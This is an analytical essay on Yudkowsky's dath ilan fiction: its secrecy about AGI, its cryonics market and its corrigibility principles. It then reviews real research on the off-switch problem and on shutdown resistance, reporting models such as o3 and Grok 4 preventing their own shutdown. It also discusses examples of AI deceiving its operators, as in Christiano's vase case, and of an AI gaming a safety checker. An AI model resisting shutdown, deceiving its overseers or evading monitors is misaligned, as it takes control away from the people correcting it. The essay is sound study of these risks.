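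If dath ilan has a 97 percent chance of bringing these people back, however revival happens, it has at most a 3 percent chance of being destroyed first, by AGI or anything else. This matters more to people who live there than whether anyone ever solves alignment.

### Can the Keepers bet without giving the secret away?

Most traders in dath ilan have never heard of AGI, so the price is informative about alignment only if the Keepers influence it. One reader argued that the Keepers would have to outbid everyone else, in which case the price would be no more than a public statement by the Keepers. Kwa suggested that ordinary people might decline to trade against someone who knows more than they do. Kwa also asked Yudkowsky, who seemed to agree with the overall interpretation.

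A press release could still be accurate. The more serious worry is that informed bets might leak the secret. Another reader suggested that Keepers could avoid this by betting as they would if they didn't know the secret. But then the price wouldn't reflect the knowledge that Kwa wants to get from it.

The Keepers probably can't avoid giving something away, but they can limit how much. Keltham sees a market price of 97 percent and concludes that the Keepers can do something they haven't revealed, but not that they are working on AGI. Traders can infer from a single price that the Keepers are optimistic without learning why, although a curious person then has a reason to start asking.

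Even if the Keepers trade freely, this market has another problem. Anyone who bets that AGI will kill everybody can't collect if they are right. Suppose dath ilan has a 50 percent chance of extinction, and a 97 percent chance of revival if it survives. The true chance of revival is then 48.5 percent. But traders who care only about their winnings will ignore the futures in which they are dead, so they will pay 97 cents for a bet that pays $1 on revival. Keltham says the price already includes the risk that Civilization doesn't survive, so dath ilan must have some way around this, though he doesn't explain how it works. Perhaps the Keepers are willing to lose money to keep the price accurate.

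### Could anyone be that sure?

Other readers thought 97 percent was too high for anything that depends on untried technology. One doubted that anyone could be so confident before reviving several people. Even a friendly superintelligence might find that the preservation had failed.

Someone replied that the premise gives dath ilan excellent neuroscience and materials science. If its methods preserve the brain's structure down to the biochemical level, all the information is there, and reading and reconstructing it would be a very difficult engineering problem but wouldn't require new physics. The reply is fair as a reading of the story, but it means that much of the confidence comes from technology Yudkowsky gave his characters.

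Forecasters on Earth are much less hopeful about Earth's cryonics. In 2018, the forecasting site Metaculus opened a question on whether anybody who has spent a year or more in cryonic storage will be revived before 2050. The median forecast, from 276 forecasters, was 2 percent. On related questions, forecasters gave a 7 percent chance of reviving someone by 2100 and a 50 percent chance of reviving or emulating someone by 2200. Keltham's forecast has no deadline, which accounts for some of the difference, but it also covers preserved people in general rather than a single revival. On the closest Metaculus question, forecasters predicted that 1.42 percent of the people preserved between 2020 and 2050 will be revived by 2200.

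The bodies also have to survive until someone can revive them. A reader suggested threats such as a political movement that wants permanent death as a punishment, or a future government that wants to hide history again and finds the freezers full of people who remember it. Each threat may be unlikely, but a thousand separate threats with an average chance of 0.003 percent each would use up the whole 3 percent. To show how unexpectedly things fail, the reader cited an annual LessWrong exercise in which trusted users try not to press a button that takes down the site's front page. One year somebody pressed it because of a message from an account with "admin" in its name.

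Another reader replied that nobody in dath ilan has a button for destroying the freezers, and that there probably aren't a thousand threats that serious. This reader cited the philosopher Toby Ord's book on existential risk, *The Precipice*, which puts the combined danger from asteroids, exploding stars and supervolcanoes at about 0.1 percent per thousand years, nearly all of it from supervolcanoes. Natural disasters therefore leave most of the 3 percent unused, at least for the first several thousand years. It is much harder to estimate how much to set aside for politics over that time, and nobody in the discussion had a good way to do it.

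### What follows from the number

Kwa reports that Yudkowsky privately confirmed that dath ilan would actually solve alignment in 97 percent of worlds, so readers don't need the market to find out what he meant. One reader still complained that the conclusion doesn't follow from anything Keltham says. That is right about the text, since the argument needs assumptions Keltham never states.

Yudkowsky also thinks that Earth will probably fail at alignment. Kwa wasn't sure whether dath ilan's advantage over Earth was better researchers or better coordination, but strongly suspected coordination.

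One of Kwa's readers asked why a world where Yudkowsky is average should do any better, given that he hasn't solved alignment. Someone answered that if the median IQ there is 143, people three standard deviations above the median have an IQ of 188 and might succeed where the average person fails. If scores follow a bell curve, about 1.3 million of dath ilan's billion people would be above 188, compared with fewer than twenty people on Earth, although IQ tests can't reliably measure scores that high.

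The person who asked the question wasn't convinced that intelligence was what we lacked. On Earth, companies can make more money by building AI recklessly than by holding back, and smarter researchers wouldn't necessarily change that. Dath ilan's restrictions remove this incentive. While they last, its researchers can keep working on alignment without worrying that somebody else will build AGI first.

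Coordination could therefore matter more, as Kwa suspects, but the 97 percent figure doesn't help us decide whether it does, because Yudkowsky also gave dath ilan extraordinary researchers, a fifth of its smart people working on the problem, and generations to solve it. He hasn't published a figure for a world with the same restrictions but ordinary researchers, which is the case that would matter most to us.

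## Could dath ilan keep AGI secret from its own people?

Dath ilan's restrictions on AGI work only if almost nobody outside the project figures out their purpose. The most drastic concealment is the Great Screen, which cuts the present population off from its entire past. Iarwain wrote when announcing *Project Lawful* that dath ilan did this "for mysterious reasons", and that very few people there know what their history was like before science.

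People in dath ilan know that the Screen exists, and Thellim knows that it covers an information hazard, which is true information whose spread can cause harm or help someone cause it. The silence about AI is harder to notice because ordinary people can't tell that anything is being hidden. AI never comes up, and neither do engineered viruses or nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules).

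When silence isn't enough to keep the secret, the Keepers can bet. In a passage collected in *How dath ilan coordinates around solving AI alignment*, Keltham says he has "absolutely no idea" why they oppose a harder push on computer science once his generation's children turn out slightly smarter. He then guesses that the subject may damage some people's thinking, and that the Keepers obviously can't explain how without doing the damage. The real reason is more likely AGI, but Keltham came up with another explanation without anyone having to lie to him.

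Unexplained bets like this one reveal to everyone which subject worries the Keepers. One of Kwa's readers thought the bets were worth making anyway. The reader argued that the Keepers have lost if computing advances too quickly, and that they built their reputation so that they could tell people to drop something and not ask too hard why.

In Brennan's *dark ilan*, schools also help keep the secret. Children learn to avoid information hazards and are told that Keepers constantly hear false reports of conspiracies. A child who later feels that something is wrong therefore has a respectable reason to ignore the feeling. Vellam, the cheese inspector, notices that nobody has ever shown him a real information hazard, although his school gave him a sweet to try when it warned him about unnaturally tempting food.

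### Noticing what isn't there

Two of Yudkowsky's characters realize that something is missing. The narrator of the 2014 confession reasons that dath ilan's serious people were imaginative enough to think of superviruses and machine intelligence, so since nobody ever mentioned either, someone must have decided that public discussion wouldn't help.

Keltham makes a similar inference in Golarion, where gods are real. He first wonders whether dath ilan once had gods too and hid them so that nobody would pray to them. Governance would have had to keep the physics behind them out of every textbook, but he thinks the Screen took about that much effort anyway. If the secret isn't gods, he still can't explain why he never heard any standard speculation about "hypothetical superagents", when so many people could have come up with it.

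In a world of a billion people, never hearing the idea of superhuman minds is strong evidence that somebody is keeping it quiet. Suppose each person has only a one-in-a-million chance of thinking of the idea and mentioning it in public. About a thousand people would do it, and the chance that nobody would is practically zero.

But neither character thinks of this argument until he has left home. The narrator says the silence was conspicuous "in retrospect", after he had seen a world where people talk about AI. It is very hard to list the ideas you have never had, so dath ilan's secret has some protection even from people who are good at this kind of reasoning.

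### Would secrecy prevent rival projects?

The case for secrecy needs three premises:

1. If fewer people know about AGI, fewer will try to build it outside the official project.
2. The people inside the project can do the work without everyone else's help.
3. Citizens would endorse the secrecy if they understood the reason for it.

If one person in ten million would start an unauthorized project after learning that AGI was possible, telling all billion people would lead to about 100 such projects. If the secret project has 2 million members and only they know, the expected number is 0.2. But insiders would also be much more capable. If each were a hundred times as likely to succeed as an outsider, they would pose as much danger as 20 outside projects, and keeping AGI secret from the public would not reduce that danger.

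A society this good at coordination could instead tell everyone about the danger and agree not to build AGI. Almost everyone in dath ilan would probably comply. The reason for secrecy is that this may not be enough, since one successful attempt to build AGI could kill everybody.

On the other hand, people who have never heard of a danger can't take precautions against it. An engineer improving the machine learning in Brennan's self-driving cars could build something dangerous without realizing it. Secrecy prevents deliberate attempts but makes accidents more likely, so dath ilan also needs slow computers and surveillance.

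Secrecy also requires extraordinarily discreet people. Two million members over a century add up to 200 million person-years. For even a 50 percent chance of no leak, each member's yearly chance of leaking the secret would have to be below about 1 in 290 million. The project can make a leak less likely by isolating its members, as Brennan's does. Vellam kept his discovery to himself for two years before deciding that he would rather live in isolation than keep inspecting cheese. A leak might also do little harm if whoever heard it went straight to a Keeper.

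Outsiders who guess the secret become a bigger problem over time. According to Yudkowsky and Ravid, dath ilan reached its average IQ of 143 by subsidizing "heritage optimization", which one of Kwa's readers describes as paying smart and altruistic people to have more children. Suppose one in a million of dath ilan's billion people is clever enough to work out AGI alone, or a thousand people in total. If the average IQ rises by 3 points and scores follow a bell curve, there will be about 2,600. This may be why the Keepers worried about teaching more computer science to a slightly smarter generation.

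Someone can also uncover the secret by working longer than other people can. Brennan gives Vellam exactly average intelligence, but Vellam can do eighty or more hours of mental work a week in a world where most people can do only twenty. He noticed that some academics quietly disappeared and that nobody published on certain subjects, and he kept looking until he understood why.

### The missing computers

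After Ben Pace copied the 2021 question-and-answer session to LessWrong, a reader objected that dath ilan couldn't slow computing without anyone realizing it. In a free market, the company with the fastest computers drives its competitors out of business. Everyone would have to agree not to build better ones, and such an agreement would be hard to hide. The reader suggested that perhaps the joke was that an AGI had already taken over dath ilan.

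Companies would have a large incentive to break such an agreement. On Earth, the number of transistors on a chip has doubled roughly every two years. A company that kept up that pace through dath ilan's ten-year stall would have chips with 32 times as many transistors as any competitor's.

Pace replied that culture can keep ideas quiet. He pointed out that the average person on Earth has never heard of some world-shaking ideas, such as iterated embryo selection, a proposal to breed several generations of selected embryos in a laboratory. He thought even the fringes would go quiet if intellectuals understood much better that they shouldn't discuss certain things in public. He also said that many Muslim countries had suppressed pornography, at least before the internet. Another reader asked for a citation and suspected that those countries had only hidden it well enough for officials to pretend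 it wasn't there. Pace admitted that the secrecy had seemed to him the least realistic part of dath ilan until he started writing his reply.

His embryo example is good evidence that most people can remain ignorant of an important idea. But the people who might build an AGI are specialists, and a specialist on Earth can look up embryo selection in a few minutes. Dath ilan would need its specialists to stay quiet and pass up a very profitable product.

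Governance can't easily limit chips by law without drawing attention, because worldwide regulations are public and people could ask the Legislator who owns the regulation why it exists. Secretly recruiting chip designers, who would pretend to burn out, would be less conspicuous. If enough of them left, progress would slow without a ban, and their former colleagues might assume that chips were close to their physical limits. But dath ilan has good physicists who could calculate those limits, and somebody might wonder why chip designers burn out so often.

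### Who corrects the people inside?

The project has a fifth of dath ilan's smart people, so it shouldn't lack talent, but secrecy shuts out most criticism. Outsiders can check the decision theory they learned at school, but they can't tell the project that it is working on the wrong problem. One of Kwa's readers supposed that the Keepers run a private prediction market for questions they can't ask in public. Another pointed out that such a market would be weaker. It would also exclude everyone whose judgment the project hadn't already shaped.

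This secrecy is odd for dath ilan. In a passage quoted in *Review Planecrash*, Keltham says the usual rule for a power you don't trust is to make it legible, give it to one person, log every use, and have somebody review the log. The secret project may well follow this rule internally, but its reviewers would all be in on the secret, so the public couldn't correct a mistake that the whole group shared.

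The reader who raised the problem of the chips made this complaint more broadly, and couldn't see how a transparent, self-repairing culture could also contain a completely secret conspiracy. A defender could reply that dath ilan is open by default and makes one exception for a danger that could kill everyone. But voters can't choose sensibly between policies on education, computing or surveillance when the main reason for those policies is a secret. And people who practice overthrowing their government every year can't learn from history how real governments go bad.

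### The cheese inspector's second conspiracy

In Brennan's story, Vellam keeps asking questions after he learns about AGI. Once he lives in the Basement of the World, he can read some of the hidden history, and the official reason for hiding it stops making sense to him.

A Keeper tells Vellam that the Screen prevents anyone from starting an independent project on existential risks. Vellam replies that hiding a century or two of history would be enough to conceal the pace of computing, and that nobody learns about thinking machines by finding out whether fire came before farming. When the Keeper brings up engineered pandemics and nanotechnology, Vellam asks whether those appeared at the same time as writing.

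The Keeper could have replied that if dath ilan had hidden only the last two centuries, everyone would know roughly when the dangerous thing happened and could guess that it involved the inventions of that period. Hiding everything gives no such clue. This is a decent reason to hide more than necessary, but it could justify hiding almost anything, and every extra secret is another that somebody might notice. Vellam, for example, has found that ships avoid a triangle of the Pacific. He had to assemble the data on shipping routes himself because it wasn't available, and he thinks its absence is suspicious too.

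He turns out to be right. In the story, magic is real, cats are sapient, and the universe is full of unaligned superintelligences that humans have made deals with throughout history. Dath ilan hid the past because it couldn't find another way to hide the evidence. AGI is the lesser information hazard, safe enough that the Keepers use it as a secret test of character.

The objection holds even though the ending is a joke. A secret about computers isn't enough to explain the loss of all history, so either dath ilan has another reason or its leaders hid far more than they needed to. Vellam could check the official explanation only because he had already joined the people hiding things. Anyone outside that group who learned about AGI would probably have accepted it as the whole explanation.

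### Lies Told To Children

In Yudkowsky's *Lies Told To Children*, a dath ilani adult recalls growing up in a village of about three thousand people. Teachers there said that every sapient life is precious, and censored children's television showed heroes caring about aliens with fourteen legs or no face. But everyone treated red-haired people as stupid and dirty. Security officers sometimes questioned them, and one red-haired janitor disappeared.

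The child finds a red-haired man hiding behind a hill with blood on his leg. Security wants him for saying that people like him deserve better. The child helps him escape, then lies to the officer who comes to the house until the officer produces a photograph. When asked why a "dirty red" was worth it, the child says that the rule about sapient life was supposed to cover everyone, and nobody had ever argued for an exception.

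The officer smiles, and the parents rush in with hugs. There is no Security. The whole village is an experiment to test whether children will resist pressure to be cruel, and it will settle a twenty-year-old prediction market with millions of hours of labor at stake. The red-haired classmates with oddly adult faces were apparently small adults in disguise. The child asks to be paid and gets at least as much as the parents. Years later, the narrator nearly always wins at storytelling nights about lies people were told as children, and values that more than the money or the knowledge of having been good and brave.

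Yudkowsky explained in the comments that adults deceive all dath ilani children to some extent, so that the children won't believe everything authorities tell them. This could make a billion people very hard to keep a secret from, but one reader suggested that it also teaches them to see most lies as harmless puzzles, because the liars usually turn out to have meant well and eventually admit it. Someone raised this way who noticed the silence about AI might suspect another test or assume that the Keepers had a good reason, and wouldn't be very alarmed in either case.

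Another reader thought the child should be more suspicious, because adults who lied about Security could be lying about the experiment too. The reader compared the situation to Mao's Hundred Flowers Campaign, in which the Chinese government invited criticism and later punished the critics. Governance would face the same doubt if it ever told the public about AGI, and in Brennan's version the doubt would be justified.

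The parents also say that if anything like Security really existed, it would be time to overthrow the government immediately. Dath ilan's AGI policy includes pervasive electronic surveillance, and presumably some agents act on what it finds. They may be much kinder than the fictional Security, but the public can't tell because it doesn't know their purpose.

### Can people agree in advance to be deceived?

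Asking the children for permission would have spoiled the test, and readers disagreed about whether payment could make up for not asking. One said they would gladly go through it a dozen times for a billion dollars. Another said no sum would make up for years of deception and hours of mortal terror. This reader also argued that even a perfect prediction of what someone wants doesn't replace asking them, because having the final say matters in itself.

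If that reader is right, the third premise isn't enough, because Governance hasn't asked its citizens, even if every one of them would endorse the secrecy after hearing the reason.

A third reader suggested judging the experiment from behind the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, where you choose rules before you know who you will be. With three thousand villagers in a population of a billion, you would have a 3-in-a-million chance of being one of them, and everyone benefits from what Civilization learns. On this view, the secret about AGI is fairer than the experiment in one respect. Nearly everyone is both deceived and protected, so no small group bears the burden for the rest. The main exceptions are the people who give up their ordinary lives to work on AGI.

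Dath ilan also hides things for gentler reasons. According to the Glowfic Wiki, it treats the concept of BDSM as an information hazard because the numbers of sadists and masochists are so unequal. Presumably many people would discover a desire they could never find a partner for. Hiding BDSM is much harder to defend than hiding AGI, because a person who learns about AGI could put everyone else at risk. Someone who learns about BDSM mostly risks their own disappointment, so they could reasonably ask to make that choice themselves.

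Dath ilan could get real consent to a general policy. Everybody there already knows that information hazards exist, so a public vote on when the Keepers may hide one, and for how long, wouldn't reveal anything. Patients on Earth agree to something similar when they join a drug trial in which they might get a placebo, but they know what the trial is for and can leave when they like. Dath ilani voters would be agreeing to deception on an unknown subject, possibly for the rest of their lives, and their grandchildren wouldn't have voted at all. Dath ilan instead has the approval of 324 Representatives, who gave it before they knew the reason.

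Governance could test the third premise by asking people who have learned the secret whether they mind having been deceived. In *dark ilan*, the Keeper says that 84 percent of people who learn an information hazard just because they can't stand ignorance later regret it. If so, most curious people would be happier not knowing, but they might still object to being misled. The project's members are also a poor sample, since they chose to join or had already agreed to keep quiet.

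Cryonics could also let Governance ask people afterward whether they minded the secrecy. If the project succeeds and revival works, almost everyone who died without knowing about AGI will wake up, and they may well say that they didn't mind. But Governance won't be able to ask anyone if the secrecy was a mistake that got everyone killed.

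## The limited AI that dath ilan plans for an emergency

The researchers in the Basement of the World might need a powerful AI before they know how to make one they fully trust, for example if someone outside the project started building an AGI. For such an emergency, they have worked out the theory of a Limited Creation, a deliberately imperfect AI that would do one job and stop. Yudkowsky lists sixteen principles for designing one in *Project Lawful*, and dath ilan would use fifteen of them.

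Dath ilan hasn't built a Limited Creation. According to a saying there, such a machine is like a bomb, and you can't act surprised when it goes off, however good your safeguards are. Suppose the machine has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone and otherwise ends the emergency. Building it then makes sense only if the emergency has more than a 10 percent chance of killing everyone. When there is no emergency, that chance is close to zero, so keeping a finished machine in reserve would add risk with almost no benefit. Keeping only the theory is much safer, and it has to be developed in advance because nobody would have time once an emergency had begun.

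Most of the principles are about corrigibility, which means that the AI lets its operators correct it or shut it down. The designers want this because they expect to get something else about the AI wrong.

### The broom that keeps pouring

Yudkowsky illustrates several principles with an enchanted broom that is told to fill a cauldron and floods the workshop. Suppose the broom scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it isn't, and always picks the action with the highest expected score. Its expected score is the probability that the cauldron is full. After a few buckets, the water reaches the brim and the broom is 99.9 percent sure that the cauldron is full. It can't be certain, because the cauldron might have a slow leak.

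| Next action | Chance the cauldron is full | Gain over the row above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop | 99.9% | |
| Keep pouring in case of a leak | 99.99% | 0.0009 |
| Enchant a second broom to help | 99.999% | 0.00009 |
| Barricade the door so nobody can empty the cauldron | 99.9999% | 0.000009 |

The gains shrink but never reach zero. Only the cauldron affects the broom's score, so water on the floor doesn't lower it, and the broom never has a reason to stop.

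Adding an off-switch doesn't help. If there is a 1-in-2,000 chance that someone will press it before the cauldron is full, the broom can gain 0.0005 by breaking the switch first, which is more than it gains from the second broom.

You could subtract 0.0005 for each extra round of pouring. The broom would still pour once more to gain 0.0009, but the round after that would gain less than the penalty. This protects the floor, but you would also have to think of everything else in the workshop that a broom could ruin. Dath ilan's principles are meant to protect things that nobody thought to list.

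### Small jobs and good-enough plans

A Limited Creation gets a task with limits on space, time, knowledge and effort. The broom might be told to have the cauldron full at noon, using at most twenty buckets, and to count 99.9 percent certainty as success. The broom would then be finished at the top row of the table. Every step of a Limited Creation's thinking is limited in the same way. It looks for ten examples of something instead of all of them, and gives up on a problem after five minutes if it hasn't found an answer.

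It also accepts the first adequate plan it finds instead of searching for the best one. Suppose a thousand plans would fill the cauldron with 99.9 percent certainty, and five of them flood the workshop. A broom that picks one of these plans at random has a 0.5 percent chance of causing a flood. A broom that searches for the surest plan will probably choose one of the five, because extreme certainty requires a huge amount of water. Dath ilan allows a search for the best answer only in small formal problems that the designers fully specified beforehand.

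Half a percent is still too high if the flood could kill everyone, so the Thing, as Yudkowsky also calls the limited AI, should use ordinary methods where it can. For example, it shouldn't engineer a superbanana if an ordinary banana will do. It also shouldn't search for the least surprising plan possible, because a plan that extreme may be strange in some other way.

Finally, the designers should split long jobs into short stages and give each stage to a separate copy of the AI. For example, one broom carries water to the door, and another carries it from there to the cauldron. The first broom has no reason to guard the cauldron overnight, because nothing that happens past the door affects its score. Some jobs can't be split like this, and Yudkowsky doesn't claim otherwise.

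### What it is allowed to value

The Thing's values should run from 0 to 1, with ordinary outcomes covering most of that range. Suppose a broom's designers instead score a flooded city at minus one trillion. If the broom then thinks of a one-in-a-billion chance that a passing wizard will flood the city, the expected loss is 1,000 points, so it abandons the cauldron, worth 1 point, and goes after the wizard. On a scale from 0 to 1, the wizard could change the broom's expected score by at most a billionth.

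Dath ilan also sets a floor for probabilities, perhaps one in a million. If the Thing can't find an adequate plan without taking rarer events into account, it should stop and report an error.

The low-impact principle generalizes the penalty for a wet floor. The Thing should change as little as possible apart from what the task requires. Yudkowsky admits that this is much easier to name than to define mathematically, especially for an AI that learns its own picture of the world. An AI told to minimize its impact above all else might cure a patient's cancer and then make sure the patient died anyway, to reduce the cure's effect on the world. The penalty for impact therefore needs an upper limit too.

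The Thing also must not contain a full description of human values, even if its designers have one. If a cosmic ray flips the sign of the broom's score, the broom empties the cauldron. The same error in an AI that maximizes everything people care about would cause it to make the world as bad as it can. A hostile superintelligence might also blackmail such an AI by threatening whatever it valued most. A hurried design is likely to contain errors, so dath ilan wants those errors to make the AI useless rather than cruel.

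### What it is allowed to think about

An AI that understands its task but not people can't plan to deceive them. Dath ilan therefore lets the Thing learn only what its task requires, and keeps different subjects apart in its reasoning. The designers list the subjects it may think about rather than the ones it must avoid, because they can't name every dangerous subject in advance.

The Thing also shouldn't model other minds in detail. Yudkowsky's main reason is that the AI might suspect it is in a simulation run by hostile aliens who will punish it unless it manipulates its operators. If it thinks there are 999 such simulations for every real Limited Creation, it will put only a 0.1 percent chance on being the real one. It might then do what the aliens want, even if it is the real one in dath ilan. An AI that never thinks about what the aliens want can't be influenced this way.

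A detailed model of a mind might also have experiences of its own, and the first principle on the list is that the Thing must have none. Yudkowsky gives a moral reason rather than a safety one. The other principles describe a mind that people keep ignorant, restrict to one job and switch off whenever they like, which would be a terrible way to treat anyone who could feel it. But he doesn't explain how the designers would check whether it had experiences, and they could easily get this wrong without noticing, because a machine with experiences might do the job just as well.

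### How the operators keep watch

The Thing should think, as far as possible, in concepts its operators already use, so that they can inspect its reasoning directly. Otherwise it would have to explain a plan they couldn't follow. It would then be choosing words to make them feel that they understand, and it could do that even if they understood nothing. People do the crucial pieces of the thinking themselves wherever that doesn't slow the work too much.

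A separate checker answers safety questions, such as whether a one-day plan will have effects a year from now. It can look further ahead than the planner because it only answers yes or no. The planner must not use these answers to improve the plan. If the checker misses 1 harmful plan in 100, a planner that submits 100 different harmful plans has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one past it.

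Everything the Thing makes, including machines and plans, must also have an off-switch and have little further effect once switched off. Switching off the Thing alone doesn't help much if something it made keeps running.

### The principle dath ilan leaves out

The sixteenth principle would replace much of this list with a general understanding of corrigibility. An AI with that understanding would work out what its operators would want if they were building something that thought faster than they did. It would invent off-switches for its helpers without being asked. It would also realize that surprising its operators for the sake of corrigibility isn't very helpful. Yudkowsky calls this anapartistic reasoning.

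Nobody in the Basement thinks they should rush to build this principle into a Limited Creation. It is much harder to define precisely than the other principles, and an AI that only seemed to understand it could fail in ways its designers hadn't prepared for. If the designers could build such a deep principle into an AI and trust the result, they should build the AI they really want instead.

This rule is sensible for an emergency, but the other fifteen principles protect only against the kinds of failure that somebody in the Basement has considered, and the sixteenth might have protected against the rest.

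### The challenge to readers

In June 2022, Yudkowsky wrote a long post on why AGI was likely to kill everyone, and its top-rated comment claimed that many other people could have written it. He responded with *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag*, in which he invited readers to write a better list of corrigibility principles before he published his own. (A "tag" is a turn in a glowfic thread.) His list was 2,169 words long and took him an afternoon. He said he had invented every principle of this kind that he knew of except myopia, the preference for short horizons, and Jessica Taylor's "quantilization", which means choosing at random among fairly good options instead of taking the top one. He also said he didn't believe in tests like this, since he would fail many that other people found easy.

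Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, wrote a list of fifteen items in about forty minutes. One reply, probably from Yudkowsky, called it the best list so far. Kulveit's list overlaps with dath ilan's on short horizons and adequate solutions, but it has more defenses that work from outside the AI. Small, fast watchdog programs would react to unusual behavior. Tripwires would impose a large penalty if the AI disturbed certain unrelated things, and the AI would not be told which ones. Kulveit also proposed penalizing the AI for every step of its reasoning, with a penalty that starts small and grows quickly.

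Two of Kulveit's items would break dath ilan's rules. One is to keep the AI unsure whether it is in a simulation, so that it behaves well in case someone is watching, but this encourages the line of thought that makes it vulnerable to imaginary aliens. The other is to have a model of human ethics judge the AI's plans, but a sign error could then make the AI work against the values in that model. Kulveit's list is better at catching an AI that misbehaves, while dath ilan's is aimed more at preventing dangerous thoughts.

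A third item, suggested by Kulveit, is an AI whose ultimate goal is to stop existing, and for which completing the task is the simplest way to do that. One reader objected that a strong enough AI might destroy the world to make sure nobody could ever rebuild the AI. Someone else defended the idea by comparing the AI to a teacher who hopes to become unnecessary, but a teacher like that cares about the students, and Kulveit's AI might not.

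Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, thought a list was the wrong approach. He wanted to know what makes a system corrigible in the first place, and used the example of an AI that breaks a vase while cleaning your house. The ratings here are illustrative:

| What the AI does | Your rating |
| --- | --- |
| Tells you | 8 |
| Cleans up and doesn't mention it | 5 |
| Hides the pieces badly, and you find out | 1 |
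| Buys an identical vase and lies convincingly | 10 |

You would hate the last option if you knew about it, but you don't know, so you give it the top rating. Christiano argued that honest behavior and successful deception both score well, while behavior in between scores worse. He took this dip as a sign that corrigibility is a natural category rather than an arbitrary collection of rules. Another reader asked whether the dip would remain when an AI has thousands of ways around it. Christiano conceded that nobody could yet define the separation precisely, and said that if they could, "we'd probably be done".

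### Why the off-switch is hard

One problem on dath ilan's list is how to build an AI that lets you press its off-switch and doesn't try to make you press it. Dath ilan considers this trivial, but the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) held workshops on it, attended by mathematicians including an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medalist, and nobody found a good answer. MIRI describes the attempt on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares. Raemon (2025), who worked on the website, reposted the account in *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*.

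Suppose an AI gets one score for following instructions if nobody presses the button, and another for shutting down cleanly if somebody does. It expects 0.9 from working and 0.6 from shutting down, so it tries to keep you away from the button. You rescale the second score so that it expects 0.9 from either, and it has no preference. Then a setback cuts what it expects from working to 0.5. Shutting down is now worth 0.4 more, so it has a reason to frighten you into pressing the button. A solution would have to keep working as the AI's prospects changed, and the AI would have to preserve it when rewriting its own code or building other machines.

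MIRI thinks the toy problem is hard because corrigibility is "anti-natural". An AI that is good at getting around obstacles will also be good at getting around its operators, who are sometimes obstacles too. MIRI grants that people haven't exhausted the problem and have worked on it far less than on string theory.

Others report progress on parts of dath ilan's plan. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi ranks five goals so strictly that no gain on a lower one can make up for a loss on a higher one. Deference to people comes first. Low impact and a bounded reward for the task, which are also on dath ilan's list, come last. Nayebi proves that this ranking produces corrigible behavior in the off-switch game, a simple model of an AI that can let a person turn it off. The proof doesn't show how to train a real system to have these goals.

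In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2025) has the AI predict how much reward each action would bring if it could block changes to its goals without losing any reward. The AI then chooses by that prediction, considering only the short term. Blocking a change gains it nothing, because the prediction already assumes that it can. Hudson found that this worked in small simulated grids and in language models instructed to reason this way. The results are encouraging, but the systems tested were far from able to outwit their operators.

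### Making corrigibility the only goal

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, wants to build an AI around the principle that dath ilan leaves out. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes training an AI whose only top-level goal is to empower certain people to guide and correct it. If the AI also had the goal of curing cancer, it would have a reason to resist being turned off before it succeeded. Giving it no other top-level goal removes that reason.

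The proposed training material borrows dath ilan's word "anapartistic" for the property, because language models already associate "corrigibility" with ethics and with balancing many people's interests. In one example, the AI's operator tells it to throw away all the food in the pantry, and it gives the unexpired cans to a food bank. This is labeled "not anapartistic" because the AI pursued a goal of its own. The AI also fails if it refuses to write Holocaust denial for its operator. The proposal includes oversight of the operators and technical limits on harmful actions, but the goal itself makes the AI only as good as the people in charge.

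Harms mainly hopes that a mostly corrigible AI will help its designers fix its remaining flaws, so that it gradually becomes more corrigible. Jeremy Gillen disputes this in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025). He imagines an engineer who can test a cargo ship only on a lake but must promise that it will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. The engineer finds leaks through testing and fixes them. After that, further tests on the lake reveal no new problems, and the ship's survival depends on how well the engineer understands storms. Gillen expects the same problem with AI, because developers can train away the bad behavior they see without knowing whether they have removed its cause.

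Gillen persuaded Harms that the hope of gradual improvement hides a serious difficulty. Harms has also withdrawn his mathematical definition of empowerment, which was meant to make AI safer. The formula took how well things would turn out in one imagined case and subtracted how well they would turn out in another. Harms found that an AI could raise its score by making the subtracted case terrible, and that case was the one that most resembled ordinary life. This flaw is close to the sign error that dath ilan fears.

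In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in October 2025, Harms called his own plan "extremely dangerous" and said it would be much wiser to slow down. He knew of no AI company pursuing it and of almost no experiments testing it. *The Veto Variable* (2026) still finds no result that settles whether training would make corrigibility stable or teach an AI to protect its goals.

### Do trained language models behave like the broom?

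Some critics doubt that any of this describes the AI we have. The broom and the button puzzle both assume an agent that maximizes a score. One commenter on MIRI's account objected that people, companies and language models don't behave much like that. Another complained that MIRI treats an AI's resistance to correction as evidence for its theory, but says the theory was only about superintelligence when the resistance proves easy to fix. Someone replied that a model may recognize an artificial test and behave accordingly, so an easy fix may not show much either.

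In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the theory needs stronger assumptions. Staying switched on helps with most goals taken one at a time, but an AI may have several goals, including respect for what people want, and these could outweigh its reasons to resist shutdown. Thorstad also thinks that leading proposals for making AI accept shutdown would make it considerably worse at its job, whereas Hudson says the transformation does not reduce performance.

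Thorstad reviews an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen models a series of math problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next one would shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, prevented the shutdown 88 to 95 percent of the time. Telling them to allow it reduced the rate to 2 percent or less for o3 and GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then told three models exactly how to allow the shutdown, and none of them resisted. This suggests that the models were mostly confused about which instruction mattered more. An employee of Palisade Research, which ran the original experiment, replied that confusion doesn't fully explain the resistance, since some models kept resisting after very explicit instructions.

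Newer tests still find some resistance, but much less. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, inserted requests to stop into records of coding work and gave seven models a way to check whether each request was genuine. Across 63,000 trials, the models failed to comply 0.8 percent of the time on one set of tasks, 1.4 percent on another and 3.6 percent on a third. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest overall rate of any model on a single set of tasks, at 11.7 percent.

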